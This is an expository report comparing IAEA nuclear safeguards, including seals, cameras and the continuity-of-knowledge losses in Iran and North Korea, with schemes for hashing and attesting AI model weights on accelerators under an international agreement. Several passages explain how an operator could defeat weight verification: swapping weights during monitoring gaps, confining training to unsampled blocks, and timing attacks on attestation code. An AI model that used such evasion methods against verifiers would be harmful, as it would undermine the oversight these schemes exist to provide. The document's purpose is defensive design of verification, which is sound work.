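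Before putting a device into service, the IAEA has outside experts look for weaknesses, as it does with seals. An Australian team examined the digital module used in an earlier generation of cameras. Richter recommends that such assessments cover the entire system as well as the encryption, which seems right because there are many ways to get around a sound algorithm. If someone has compromised a security-critical part of a device, the IAEA cannot authenticate information from it, and so cannot draw independent conclusions even from its genuine pictures.

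In the European Union, which includes Finland, the European Commission also applies its own safeguards under the Euratom Treaty. The IAEA authorises some equipment for joint use with a regional authority, a state or an operator, under arrangements intended to preserve the agency's independence. Sharing this equipment saves money and reduces disruption at the plant, but someone must decide who holds the keys and who services the device.

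The IAEA selects its cameras, tests them and controls their keys before they enter the operator's building. An AI verifier might not have this advantage, because an accelerator that reports on its own weights would belong to the operator from the start.

### When power or transmission fails

The NGSS camera has batteries that can run it for extended periods during a power cut, and systems that transmit data also keep an internal recording as a backup. Richter describes the principle as loss-free recording at the sensor, so that a mains failure or a broken link further along doesn't cause data loss. He gives three months as an example of how long a device must work without failing between visits.

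When a link fails, the agency loses early warning. The warning time for spent fuel is one to three months, so an outage of a few days matters little. But if the link stayed down until a quarterly visit, the whole warning time could pass before anybody saw the pictures. Devices therefore also transmit "state of health" data on their own condition. If these reports arrive regularly, the agency can spot a failing battery or signs of tampering in time to send a technician, and it can treat an unexpected gap in the reports as a reason to visit.

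A power failure that outlasts a camera's battery leaves a permanent gap in its images. An electronic seal without power also cannot log an opening, but it has a separate battery, so the two should rarely fail together.

Richter notes that the agency may want remote access to update software or trace faults, and that such access always carries some risk of intrusion. He expects operators to allow it only if the agency can meet their security concerns. Some systems also delay the transmission of pictures, and an operator may then want assurance that nobody has changed the delay.

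### Two measures with no common way of failing

Dual containment and surveillance covers the same route to the material with two measures that work independently and have no common way of failing. The IAEA normally uses it where the material would be difficult to remeasure. The second measure increases confidence in the result and reduces the need to remeasure, so the approach suits casks well.

Fitting two devices does not guarantee this independence. Fournier reports that inspectors typically pair the COBRA fibre-optic seal with a metal cap seal to improve reliability. The two seals have different mechanisms, so a trick that opens one may not work on the other. However, someone who cuts through the cask wall bypasses both seals. A seal and a camera have less in common, but they might still share a power supply, a data cabinet or a technician with access to both.

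Efforts to save data can also weaken the camera as a second measure. Richter describes systems that record pictures only when radiation reaches a certain level or when someone attaches or detaches an electronic seal. This greatly reduces the number of pictures to review. But an operator who found a way to open the cask without triggering the seal would also keep the camera from recording. Taking additional pictures on a timer would keep the camera independent of the seal.

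A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a seal and a camera each miss 5% of improper openings. If their failures are independent, the share that both miss is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Now add a 2% chance that a single cause, such as a corrupt technician, defeats both at once:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%.

The chance of missing an opening is about nine times higher, and the shared cause accounts for almost all of that chance. On these figures, a perfect camera would still leave a 2% chance of failure. Separating the power supplies, the keys and the staff would probably reduce the risk more than buying better devices.

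### Conclusive and inconclusive results

After reviewing the seals and pictures, the agency decides whether the result is conclusive. A result is conclusive if the devices worked and the evidence shows whether anybody gained access. It is favourable if the seal is intact and the cameras recorded nothing unexpected, and unfavourable if there was an undeclared opening. A result is inconclusive if the evidence cannot show whether anybody gained access, for instance because the lights failed or a seal is too damaged to read.

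Seals can make this judgement look more certain than it is. The IAEA treats checking a seal as a yes-or-no test in its statistics, and planners often assume that such tests are error-free because this simplifies the calculation. That assumption seems optimistic, given the Los Alamos team's success at defeating seals.

When a seal or camera gives an inconclusive result, inspectors check other evidence from the same period. For example, if a flat battery stops a camera at a cask store from recording for six hours but the electronic seal's log shows no opening, the agency can normally rely on the seal. If both records have a gap at the same time, inspectors have to measure the material itself to resolve the anomaly. Until then, they can use seals to "freeze" the unverified material so that nobody can move it unnoticed.

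How hard it is to restore lost continuity of knowledge depends on where the fuel is. If it is in a pool, inspectors can measure it again. At a dry store, they might first take radiation readings from outside the cask, and in the worst case the operator would have to move the cask somewhere with enough shielding to open it. For a canister under backfill, there may be no practical remedy.

Most gaps in monitoring have innocent causes, and an inconclusive result is not an accusation. But if gaps had no consequences, an operator could arrange a power cut whenever it wanted one. A verifier therefore has to follow up every gap and watch for patterns, such as a camera that fails only when the crane is in use.

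A gap in the surveillance record would be harder to repair for AI weights than for spent fuel, even though hashing weights again would be far easier than opening a cask. The operator could run different weights during the gap and restore the originals before the check, so a matching hash would not show what had run. An agreement on weights would therefore have to specify in advance what happens if the record is inconclusive.

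## Lost continuity of knowledge in Iran and North Korea

In Iran and North Korea, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge over whole parts of a nuclear programme. The agency knew at once that its monitoring had stopped, but it was harder to work out what had happened during the gap. How much anyone could still establish depended on what had gone unmonitored.

### Withheld recordings and removed cameras

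The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal that Iran signed with six powers in 2015, gave the IAEA far more access than an ordinary safeguards agreement. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) describes seals, cameras, sensors and daily inspections. The agency also monitored the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It tracked rotors (the tubes that spin) and bellows (the flexible joints between sections of tube). Since every centrifuge needs a rotor, a count of rotors gives an upper limit on how many machines a country can have built.

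The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its own commitments, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether. The cameras ran for a while longer, but Iran kept the recordings. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021), Iran agreed to hand over the data at an unspecified later date, an arrangement meant to preserve continuity of knowledge. A one-month extension of the arrangement expired on 24 June 2021.

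The arrangement resembled escrow, except that Iran, the party under inspection, held the recordings. Digital signatures can stop an operator from forging pictures, but not from withholding them. The agency also could not tell whether a camera had failed months earlier until it had the recordings. International Crisis Group quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, telling the Board that the agency's confidence in its continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time" because Iran would not let it reach the equipment. In September 2021 Iran agreed to renew access to a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, then refused it. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* recounts that by November Grossi was blaming that refusal for problems in restoring surveillance across the programme.

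In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. As a result, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The agency says it will not be able to restore continuity of knowledge in any of these areas. Even if Iran handed over all the recordings it has withheld, they would not cover anything after June 2022.

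Iran still had its ordinary safeguards agreement, however, and inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants under it. The dates on which the agency last verified each part of the programme, as they stood in September 2025, are far apart:

| Part of the programme | Last verified |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacture | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
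| Stocks of enriched uranium | 17 May 2025 |
| Main enrichment plant, Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Fordow enrichment plant | 10 June 2025 |
| Pilot enrichment plant, Natanz | 11 June 2025 |

In early June 2025, the agency had a good idea of how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was. Inspectors could also see the more than 20,000 centrifuges in the three plants, but they did not know how many others Iran had built since 2021 and put somewhere else.

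### The June 2025 war

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that day and the agency cancelled the visit. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting went on until 24 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The attack caused the gap in inspections by making them dangerous, and Iran's decision to suspend cooperation prolonged it. The two sides have argued ever since about which cause matters more.

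On the first day of the war, Iran's foreign minister also signalled that the material might move when he wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded facility. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* says that Iran promised to explain these measures in due time.

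The agency then estimated that Iran had held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. The 440.9 kg figure is partly an estimate, though news reports often present it as a measurement. According to a footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency had verified 432.9 kg. It estimated the other 8 kg, less than 2% of the 440.9 kg, from Iran's reports and the plants' past operation, so the uncertainty at the start of the gap was small.

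The quantity is not small. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235,

or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. This agrees with Grossi's own remark that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, should Iran decide to make them.

### No access to the bombed sites

The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of such highly enriched material, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. The agency made none of the about 17 checks that this schedule would have required between 13 June 2025 and the end of November 2026.

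Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister signed an agreement on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, and Iran then let inspectors into some undamaged facilities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* lists the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran research reactor among them. But the UN reimposed sanctions on Iran that September. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for information on the stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant still under construction, but none of the bombed ones.

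Satellite images only partly made up for the IAEA's lack of access. They showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The agency also observed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but said it could not confirm the purpose without access.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and all inspections stopped. They resumed on 1 June with a three-day visit to Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, so inspectors could not learn anything there about the 60% stock. In its June report the IAEA wrote that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium.

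Grossi told the IAEA Board on 7 September that Iran had provided neither information about its declared facilities nor access to them. Two days later the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

On 13 November the agency circulated its next report. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi's finding that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The agency could not locate the 440.9 kg, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. It also had not seen the fourth enrichment plant. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that, 17 months after Iran declared the plant, the agency did not know its exact location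 or whether it contained nuclear material.

The double negative in Grossi's finding matters because he was not accusing Iran of diversion. He had said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had stayed where it was before the war, but an impression is much weaker evidence than a monthly check.

When the Board met on 19 November, Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim of the attacks (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

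### What renewed access could recover

If Iran let inspectors back in, they could learn a lot about the uranium. Iran stored its 60% enriched material as uranium hexafluoride, a solid at room temperature that operators keep in cylinders. Inspectors could weigh each cylinder, measure the enrichment from gamma rays passing through the cylinder wall, and send samples to a laboratory. Finding about 440.9 kg at 60% would mostly settle whether the declared stock was intact, because Iran could have replaced missing material only with an equal amount from somewhere else.

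A smaller figure would be much harder to interpret. If inspectors found 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, just under one significant quantity. Iran might have taken it, or a bomb might have burst a cylinder. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves a residue that nobody could collect and weigh with much accuracy. Some cylinders might also be under collapsed rock. After a war, the material accountancy would therefore have an additional error that no instrument can remove. Iran already owes the agency a special report on the location and condition of the material, which would at least give inspectors a declaration to check.

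Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the particles they collect. According to an explainer republished by Georgia Tech, a laboratory can read the enrichment level from a particle smaller than a speck of dust. Particles at 90% would be strong evidence that somebody had produced or handled weapons-grade uranium there, but they would not show how many kilograms there had been or where the material went.

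Inspectors could count every centrifuge that Iran showed them, but that would give only a minimum for the total. To find out how many Iran had made, they would need production logs, purchase records and accounts from staff, nearly all of which Iran controls. The June 2025 strikes also destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop and hit others at Tehran and Isfahan, so some of the physical evidence is probably gone. This uncertainty makes the missing uranium more worrying, because a country with 60% material needs comparatively few centrifuges to enrich it to weapons grade.

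Uncertainty about production grows with the length of the gap. If a plant can make at most r kilograms a day and nobody watches it for t days, undeclared production could be anything from zero to

r × t.

Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew by 32.3 kg in about 27 days before the war, or about 1.2 kg a day. At that rate, a month without monitoring would add about 36 kg of uranium containing about 22 kg of uranium-235, which is most of a significant quantity. The monthly check therefore looks about right for a plant like Iran's. The same reasoning applies to centrifuges, but over a longer gap. If Iran's workshops could make N machines a month, the undeclared total after the 69 months from February 2021 to November 2026 could be anywhere from zero to 69N, less whatever production the bombing prevented.

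Uncertainty about location, by contrast, arose mostly in the first week, because Iran could have driven the cylinders across the country in a day or two. Another year adds few places where they could be. For the 60% stock, uncertainty about location probably matters more than continued production, because the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to have been operating.

Inspectors could also set a new baseline by counting what was there, sealing it and keeping a continuous record from that day on. This would serve a future agreement well enough, but the earlier gap would remain, and the new count would not include any centrifuges or uranium that Iran had already hidden.

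### The North Korean samples of 1992

Inspectors can sometimes learn a lot about years when they were not present, as they did in North Korea. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel just once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams from a few damaged fuel rods.

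Inspectors at the Yongbyon nuclear centre sampled the plutonium, the liquid waste, and dust from the equipment. Two features of the samples contradicted North Korea's declaration.

The first was the age of the plutonium. Reactor-made plutonium includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium and so sets a clock to zero. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is roughly

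R(t) = e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.3 ≈ 0.0485 per year.

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three, and a good laboratory can easily tell these values apart. Material separated in a single operation should have a single age, but the IAEA's analysts found several ages, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The other discrepancy concerned isotopes, the variants of an element that differ in mass. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes in its plutonium. If all the plutonium had come from one batch, the product and the traces left in the waste should have contained the same mixture of isotopes. They did not match, so North Korea probably had more plutonium or more waste than it had declared.

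The dust samples could show when North Korea had separated plutonium but not how much, which was the most important question. It might have been a few more grams or several kilograms. To find out, the agency asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of two sites it suspected held waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty, a step it later suspended. The fuel inside the reactor was then the best remaining evidence.

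### The 1994 fuel unloading

The small reactor at Yongbyon started up in 1986 with a core of roughly 8,000 fuel rods. North Korea said that most of the original rods were still in place. American officials suspected that it had replaced much of the core during a long shutdown in 1989. If so, the fuel it removed might have yielded enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

The rods themselves could have settled this. Fission leaves products such as caesium-137 in the fuel, and their quantity reflects how much the rod has been used. By 1994 an original rod would have had eight years of exposure, against about five for one loaded in 1989. But exposure also depends on where in the core a rod sits, since there are more neutrons in the middle than at the edge. Take some invented figures:

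- a rod at the centre gains 1 unit of exposure per year
- a rod near the edge gains 0.6 units per year

After eight years the edge rod has 4.8 units, and a central rod loaded in 1989 has 5. An inspector who measures about 4.9 units cannot tell which rod it is without knowing its position.

The IAEA therefore wanted to select rods from known positions as they came out and set them aside for later measurement. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without agreeing to this. It worked quickly and stored the rods in a way that did not show where each had been in the core. In early June the agency told the Security Council that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history from selected rods with enough confidence.

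The evidence lay in the arrangement of the 8,000 rods, and North Korea destroyed that evidence without hiding or destroying any of the rods. All the fuel was still in the pool, where inspectors could count it and, in principle, measure it, but measuring the rods one by one could now give only a much vaguer answer. Because an ordinary count would not have recorded the arrangement, verifiers should probably decide before any irreversible step which facts about the present arrangement they will want later.

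Other evidence of the reactor's plutonium production may survive in the graphite blocks that slow its neutrons. The neutrons gradually transform impurities in the graphite, so scientists can take small samples and estimate how much plutonium the reactor has produced over its lifetime. Sampling would require access to the core and North Korea's consent.

| Trace | What it can reveal | How it can be lost |
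|---|---|---|
| Americium in separated plutonium | When somebody last purified it | Purifying it again, or mixing batches |
| Mixture of plutonium isotopes | Roughly how long the fuel was in a reactor | Mixing batches |
| Fission products in a fuel rod | The rod's total exposure | Losing the record of its position |
| Changed impurities in graphite | Lifetime output of the reactor | Removing or destroying the core |
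| Uranium particles on surfaces | Enrichment levels handled there | Thorough cleaning or demolition |

An operator who understands these methods can work against them. For example, purifying plutonium again removes the americium that shows when it was last purified. But this requires a chemical plant and produces new waste, which is also evidence. Digital weights carry no physical traces like these that inspectors could use to reconstruct their history.

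### Detection without repair

Under an October 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor and the IAEA monitored the freeze. The unloaded fuel went into canisters under the agency's watch. This arrangement lasted until December 2002, when North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors returned in 2007 under another agreement, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. Since then, as Georgia Tech explains, outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, seismic readings and airborne traces such as radioactive xenon.

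The seals and cameras worked in North Korea in 2002, and the IAEA knew about the breach immediately. Better equipment would not have given the agency much more warning or kept its inspectors in the country, because it can make a breach harder to hide but has no effect on a government that is willing to commit one openly.

The Board and the Security Council decide what happens next, and in Iran's case the Board moved slowly. In June 2025, the day before the Israeli attack, it found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities. The IAEA's statute required the Board to report this finding to the Security Council, but the Board put off doing so at five successive meetings. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says that this patience did not improve Iran's cooperation. Former officials told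 CNN that the agency had sometimes played down problems to avoid confrontation with Iran.

It is hard to know whether a faster report would have worked better. Russia and China voted against the September resolution, and either can veto action in the Security Council. The Board had reported Iran to the Council once before, in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions, but the JCPOA's intrusive monitoring did not begin until 2016, after long negotiations. North Korea accepted inspectors again in 1994 and 2007 because it had made a deal each time, and it ended both arrangements when it no longer wanted them.

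Iran also accuses the IAEA of being ready to pass secrets to the countries that bombed it, a reason for refusing inspectors that did not arise in the same form at Yongbyon. Whether or not the accusation is true, an inspector's record of where the 60% uranium is would be useful to anyone planning another strike. A state that expects an attack may therefore see restored monitoring as a danger, and stricter inspection terms would add to that fear. Grossi's November report therefore proposes "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran has ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances", but not all cooperation.

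## Hashing and attesting weights on an accelerator

A verifier can measure weights more exactly than inspectors can measure nuclear fuel, because a hash covers every bit of a model and can be compared exactly with the baseline. The weak point is that the hash usually has to be computed on the operator's own hardware, either the accelerator that holds the weights or the computer it is plugged into.

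### One check, step by step

Suppose an operator runs a declared model on a rack of accelerators. A complete check would go like this:

1. **Agree the baseline.** The operator and the verifier hash the declared weights together, and each keeps the result. They also fix the order in which the weights go into the hash, because the same numbers in a different order give a different hash.
2. **Load the weights.** The operator copies the model from storage into the accelerators' memory.
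3. **Send a nonce.** The verifier chooses when to send it.
4. **Read the memory.** Trusted code on the machine reads the weights from the memory that the accelerator computes with. Reading the file on disk would not be enough, since the accelerator might hold something else.
5. **Compute the answer.** The code hashes what it has read.
6. **Sign it.** The device signs the hash and the nonce with a secret key that the operator cannot extract.
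7. **Compare.** The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hash with the baseline.

A nonce in the signature proves that the signature is new, but the signed hash might be a month old. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a design for running a model on several parties' private data, hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every later answer. A verifier who accepts that hash is trusting the machine to have kept the weights unchanged since startup.

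The verifier could instead ask for a hash of the nonce and the weights together, h(nonce ‖ W), which nobody can compute before the nonce arrives. But to check the answer, the verifier would need its own copy of the weights, which the operator will not want to hand over. The operator could also compute the answer from a copy on disk, a problem that timed memory tests try to solve. The practical compromise is for trusted code to reread the memory at each challenge and sign the ordinary hash, h(W), together with the new nonce, though the result is then only as reliable as that code.

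### Hash trees

Verifiers can avoid reading the whole model every time by using a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The parties cut the weights into blocks and hash each block. They then join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and continue until one hash is left, the root, which serves as the baseline. With four blocks A, B, C and D:

h_AB = h(h_A ‖ h_B)

h_CD = h(h_C ‖ h_D)

root = h(h_AB ‖ h_CD)

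To check block C without reading A, B or D, a verifier hashes C and combines the hash with h_D and then with h_AB. If the result equals the root, C is unchanged.

A hash tree keeps the proof for each block small, even for a large model. One trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1 TB, or a million blocks of 1 MB. The tree has 20 levels, because each level halves the number of hashes and 2²⁰ is just over a million. Proving one block therefore takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The whole tree has about two million hashes and takes up about 64 MB.

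The 640 bytes do not include the block itself. If the operator sent only the block's hash, it could delete the model and still answer every challenge using the 64 MB tree. If it sent the block, the verifier would receive 1 MB of secret weights each time and could eventually assemble much of the model. Trusted code on the operator's machine therefore still has to read and hash the block.

A tree also means that recording a permitted update takes less computation. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose recomputing only the branches above the changed parts. In the example, changing one block would require hashing that block and recomputing the 20 hashes above it.

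### How many blocks to sample

If a fraction f of the blocks has changed and the verifier checks n blocks at random, the probability of finding at least one changed block is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The nonce should determine which blocks to check. If the operator could predict the choice, it would need to keep only those blocks correct.

| Changed blocks, out of a million | Fraction f | Chance that 3,000 samples detect it |
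|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 67 | 0.0067% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.3% |

The middle row corresponds to one 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix, a plausible size for a single component of a large model. For a 95% chance of detection, a verifier needs about 3/f samples. If one block in a million has changed, that means three million random draws, more work than reading every block once.

Ordinary further training adjusts weights throughout a model, so nearly every 1 MB block would differ and a few samples would reveal the change. But an operator who knew about the sampling could confine the training to a few blocks. A verifier therefore needs a full hash at the start, after every reload, and whenever a small change would matter. Between full hashes, frequent samples can catch large changes with little computation, since 3,000 blocks are only 0.3% of the model.

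Hashing all of a model's weights should take minutes. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) hashed a 5.47 GB dataset in 3.06 seconds on an ordinary processor, or about 1.8 GB per second. At that rate, a 1 TB model would take a little over nine minutes. If the service had to stop during hashing, one full hash a day would take up about 0.6% of its running time. Sixteen machines each hashing a sixteenth of the model would finish in about 35 seconds.

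Spoczynski and Melara estimate that ordinary processors would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models averaging 50 GB, or 6 to 12 minutes per terabyte. They argue for hashing on the GPU instead, where memory can deliver up to 3 TB per second. At that speed, hashing 1 TB would take a third of a second, but this is a theoretical best case based on memory speed, and they did not measure it.

### What GPU attestation covers

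Some current GPUs can sign reports about themselves, but those reports do not cover the weights. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, the report from NVIDIA's H100 covers the driver, firmware and other configuration. It lets a customer confirm that the chip is genuine and running in its confidential mode, which is meant to protect a workload from the owner of the machine.

The order of events also shows that the attestation report concerns the chip and not the model. In confidential mode, NVIDIA requires the user or the control software to mark the GPU as ready after attestation, and the GPU can't accept work until then.

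Attestation is quick. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that it took about 1.18 seconds in total, averaged over 100 runs, on a system that combines an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H200. However, the verification software did not recognise some of the H200's measurements, so the testers skipped those. A treaty verifier could not safely skip them, because they might come from an altered component.

To include the weights, trusted software has to hash them separately and attach the result to the signed report. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system that does this on an Intel processor and an H100:

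1. Intel's hardware measures the software of an isolated virtual machine as it starts.
2. The virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU and obtains the GPU's own report.
3. It reads the model into protected memory and hashes it.
4. It runs the requested job, using the GPU, and hashes the output.
5. It puts the challenge, the name of the operation and all the hashes into a report, which Intel's hardware signs.

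The verifier then has reason to believe the hash, because a genuine signature means the virtual machine ran the expected software, and that software hashes whatever it loads. But it hashes the weights on the processor's side, before they reach the GPU, so the verifier has to infer what is in the GPU's memory from the protected connection and the approved software.

Spoczynski and Melara are concerned that an attacker with access to GPU memory could alter the weights after such a check but before they are used. They propose hashing the weights on the GPU itself. They list hardware attestation of that hash as a future capability, which depends on an Intel extension that brings accelerators inside the protected zone.

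Chantasantitam's team also assumes that nobody taps the memory connections or swaps the GPU, which is a large assumption when the suspected party owns the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a separate secure processor attached to the accelerator, which could save snapshots of the accelerator's memory and compare them with the declared work. They estimated that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. The processor would give the verifier its own instrument, provided the operator could not open it unnoticed.

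### SAGE: attestation by stopwatch

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes an early GPU attestation method that uses only software on the GPU side and needs no secret key inside the chip. The paper tests it on NVIDIA's A100, an older GPU. A verifier program in a protected area of the main processor sends the GPU a challenge. The GPU then runs a program that reads its own code in an unpredictable order and combines what it reads into a checksum. The verifier accepts the checksum only if it is correct and arrives in time.

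The time limit matters because an operator who has altered the program needs extra instructions to make each read return the original code, and those instructions take time. The program also occupies all 108 of the A100's processing units and as many registers as it can, to leave no spare capacity for cheating.

The genuine program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the team set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. When they added a single idle instruction to the program's loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, so they could detect even one extra instruction, though by a margin of only 0.2 milliseconds. About 0.5% of runs of the genuine program would exceed the limit, and the verifier would then repeat the test.

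This result comes from a version without an important safeguard. An attacker might run an altered program from one place in memory while computing the checksum over a clean copy elsewhere. To prevent this, the program has to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. With that feature, it used only 75% of the GPU's peak performance, which left room for an attacker's instructions. The team could restore full use, but the verifier then needed 8 to 39 minutes to compute the expected answer, which the team considered impractical.

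By the same sampling formula, 2.5 million random reads over 524,288 memory locations have a 0.85% chance of missing a particular location. Ivanov and colleagues call this negligible, but a verifier facing a government might want more reads.

SAGE checks its own code, not a model's weights. Once the GPU program passes the test, it agrees on a key with the verifier and accepts only authenticated commands, so a verifier could use it to start a program that hashes weights. The neural network used in SAGE's trial had about 79,000 weights, far fewer than a frontier model. SAGE also assumes that the attacker is remote and that the verifier knows the exact GPU and its clock speed. An operator with physical access could replace the GPU with a faster one.

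### Ascend-CC: checking weights as they load

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, built a check of the model into the accelerator, by modifying the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A. Their design treats the host computer as hostile and trusts only the accelerator. It works as follows:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights, and the small programs that process them, with a key shared with the accelerator. The owner also attaches authentication codes, short tags that nobody can produce without the key.
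2. The host copies the encrypted model into the accelerator's memory.
3. The firmware cuts off the host's access to that memory.
4. The accelerator checks that the programs are genuine and in the right order, then checks and decrypts the weights.
5. The memory stays locked until the host unloads the model or an interruption occurs.

Locking the weights before checking them prevents the host from swapping them between the two steps. In safeguards terms, the lock is a form of containment.

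The overhead is small for large models. On Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the team generally measured less than 0.1% extra inference time. A model of 125 million parameters took 50% to 71% longer to load and ran about 16% slower on very short inputs, but less than 1% slower on inputs of about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words). Decryption and checking ran at about 1.6 GB per second for larger pieces of data, close to the hashing rate above.

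Dhar and colleagues wanted to protect a model's owner from a dishonest cloud company. Under a treaty, the owner is the party being inspected, and because it holds the key, it could attach valid codes to a newly trained model. A verifier would also need the firmware to report a hash of the loaded weights, signed with a key the owner does not hold.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Later designs differ mainly in how often they read the weights. *AttestLLM* (2025), which is designed for models that run on a user's own device, checks some of the model's layers each time the model has generated a fixed number of tokens. Checking more often or checking more layers gives stronger evidence but slows the model more.

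| Design | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | The checking program's own code | Before a job starts |
| Dhar and colleagues | Codes on the weights and programs | When the model loads |
| *AttestLLM* | Some of the layers | At intervals during use |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Hashes of the model, input and output | With each attested operation |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | One hash of all the weights | At startup |

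Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% overhead for common operations. Hashing a model again for every question would still be slow. Their 15 GB version of Llama 3.1 would take about eight seconds to hash each time, at the rate they measured for the dataset.

In their experiments with datasets, hashing time depended heavily on where the data were kept. When they loaded the 5.47 GB dataset into protected memory, they had to hash it only once, which took about three seconds. Hashing took more than six and a half hours when they left the dataset on disk, where an attacker could alter it at any time. They then had to hash each record as the program read it, using a slower kind of hash that gives the same result whatever the reading order. This gives a verifier a strong reason to insist that weights stay in protected memory between checks.

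### Who vouches for the baseline

All of these checks compare the weights with a reference value that somebody has to supply. Chantasantitam's team assumes that a trusted authority supplies it, but two rival states would not have one. If the operator computed the reference value alone, it could hash any file it liked. The two sides could instead hash the weights together, on a machine that both had examined and that neither could use to copy the model.

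Scher and Thiergart propose matching the weights used in evaluations with those in service. This would be useful because the baseline would then refer to a model whose abilities the verifier had measured.

The baseline should also cover more than the weights. An operator can change a model's answers without changing its weights by altering the tokenizer (which turns text into numbers), the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user's question) or the program that runs the model. Chantasantitam's system hashes the tokenizer as well as the weights, and the *Trusted Model Environment* design ties each answer to a fixed system prompt.

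Someone must also vouch for the key that signs the report, and in hardware-based designs this is the manufacturer. A Chinese verifier in an American data centre would depend on certificates from Intel and NVIDIA, and an American verifier checking Ascend chips would depend on Huawei. The IAEA avoids this dependence by controlling the keys in its own cameras. Hashing cannot remove it, because a verifier cannot tell a false hash with a valid signature from a true one.

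### Models split across chips

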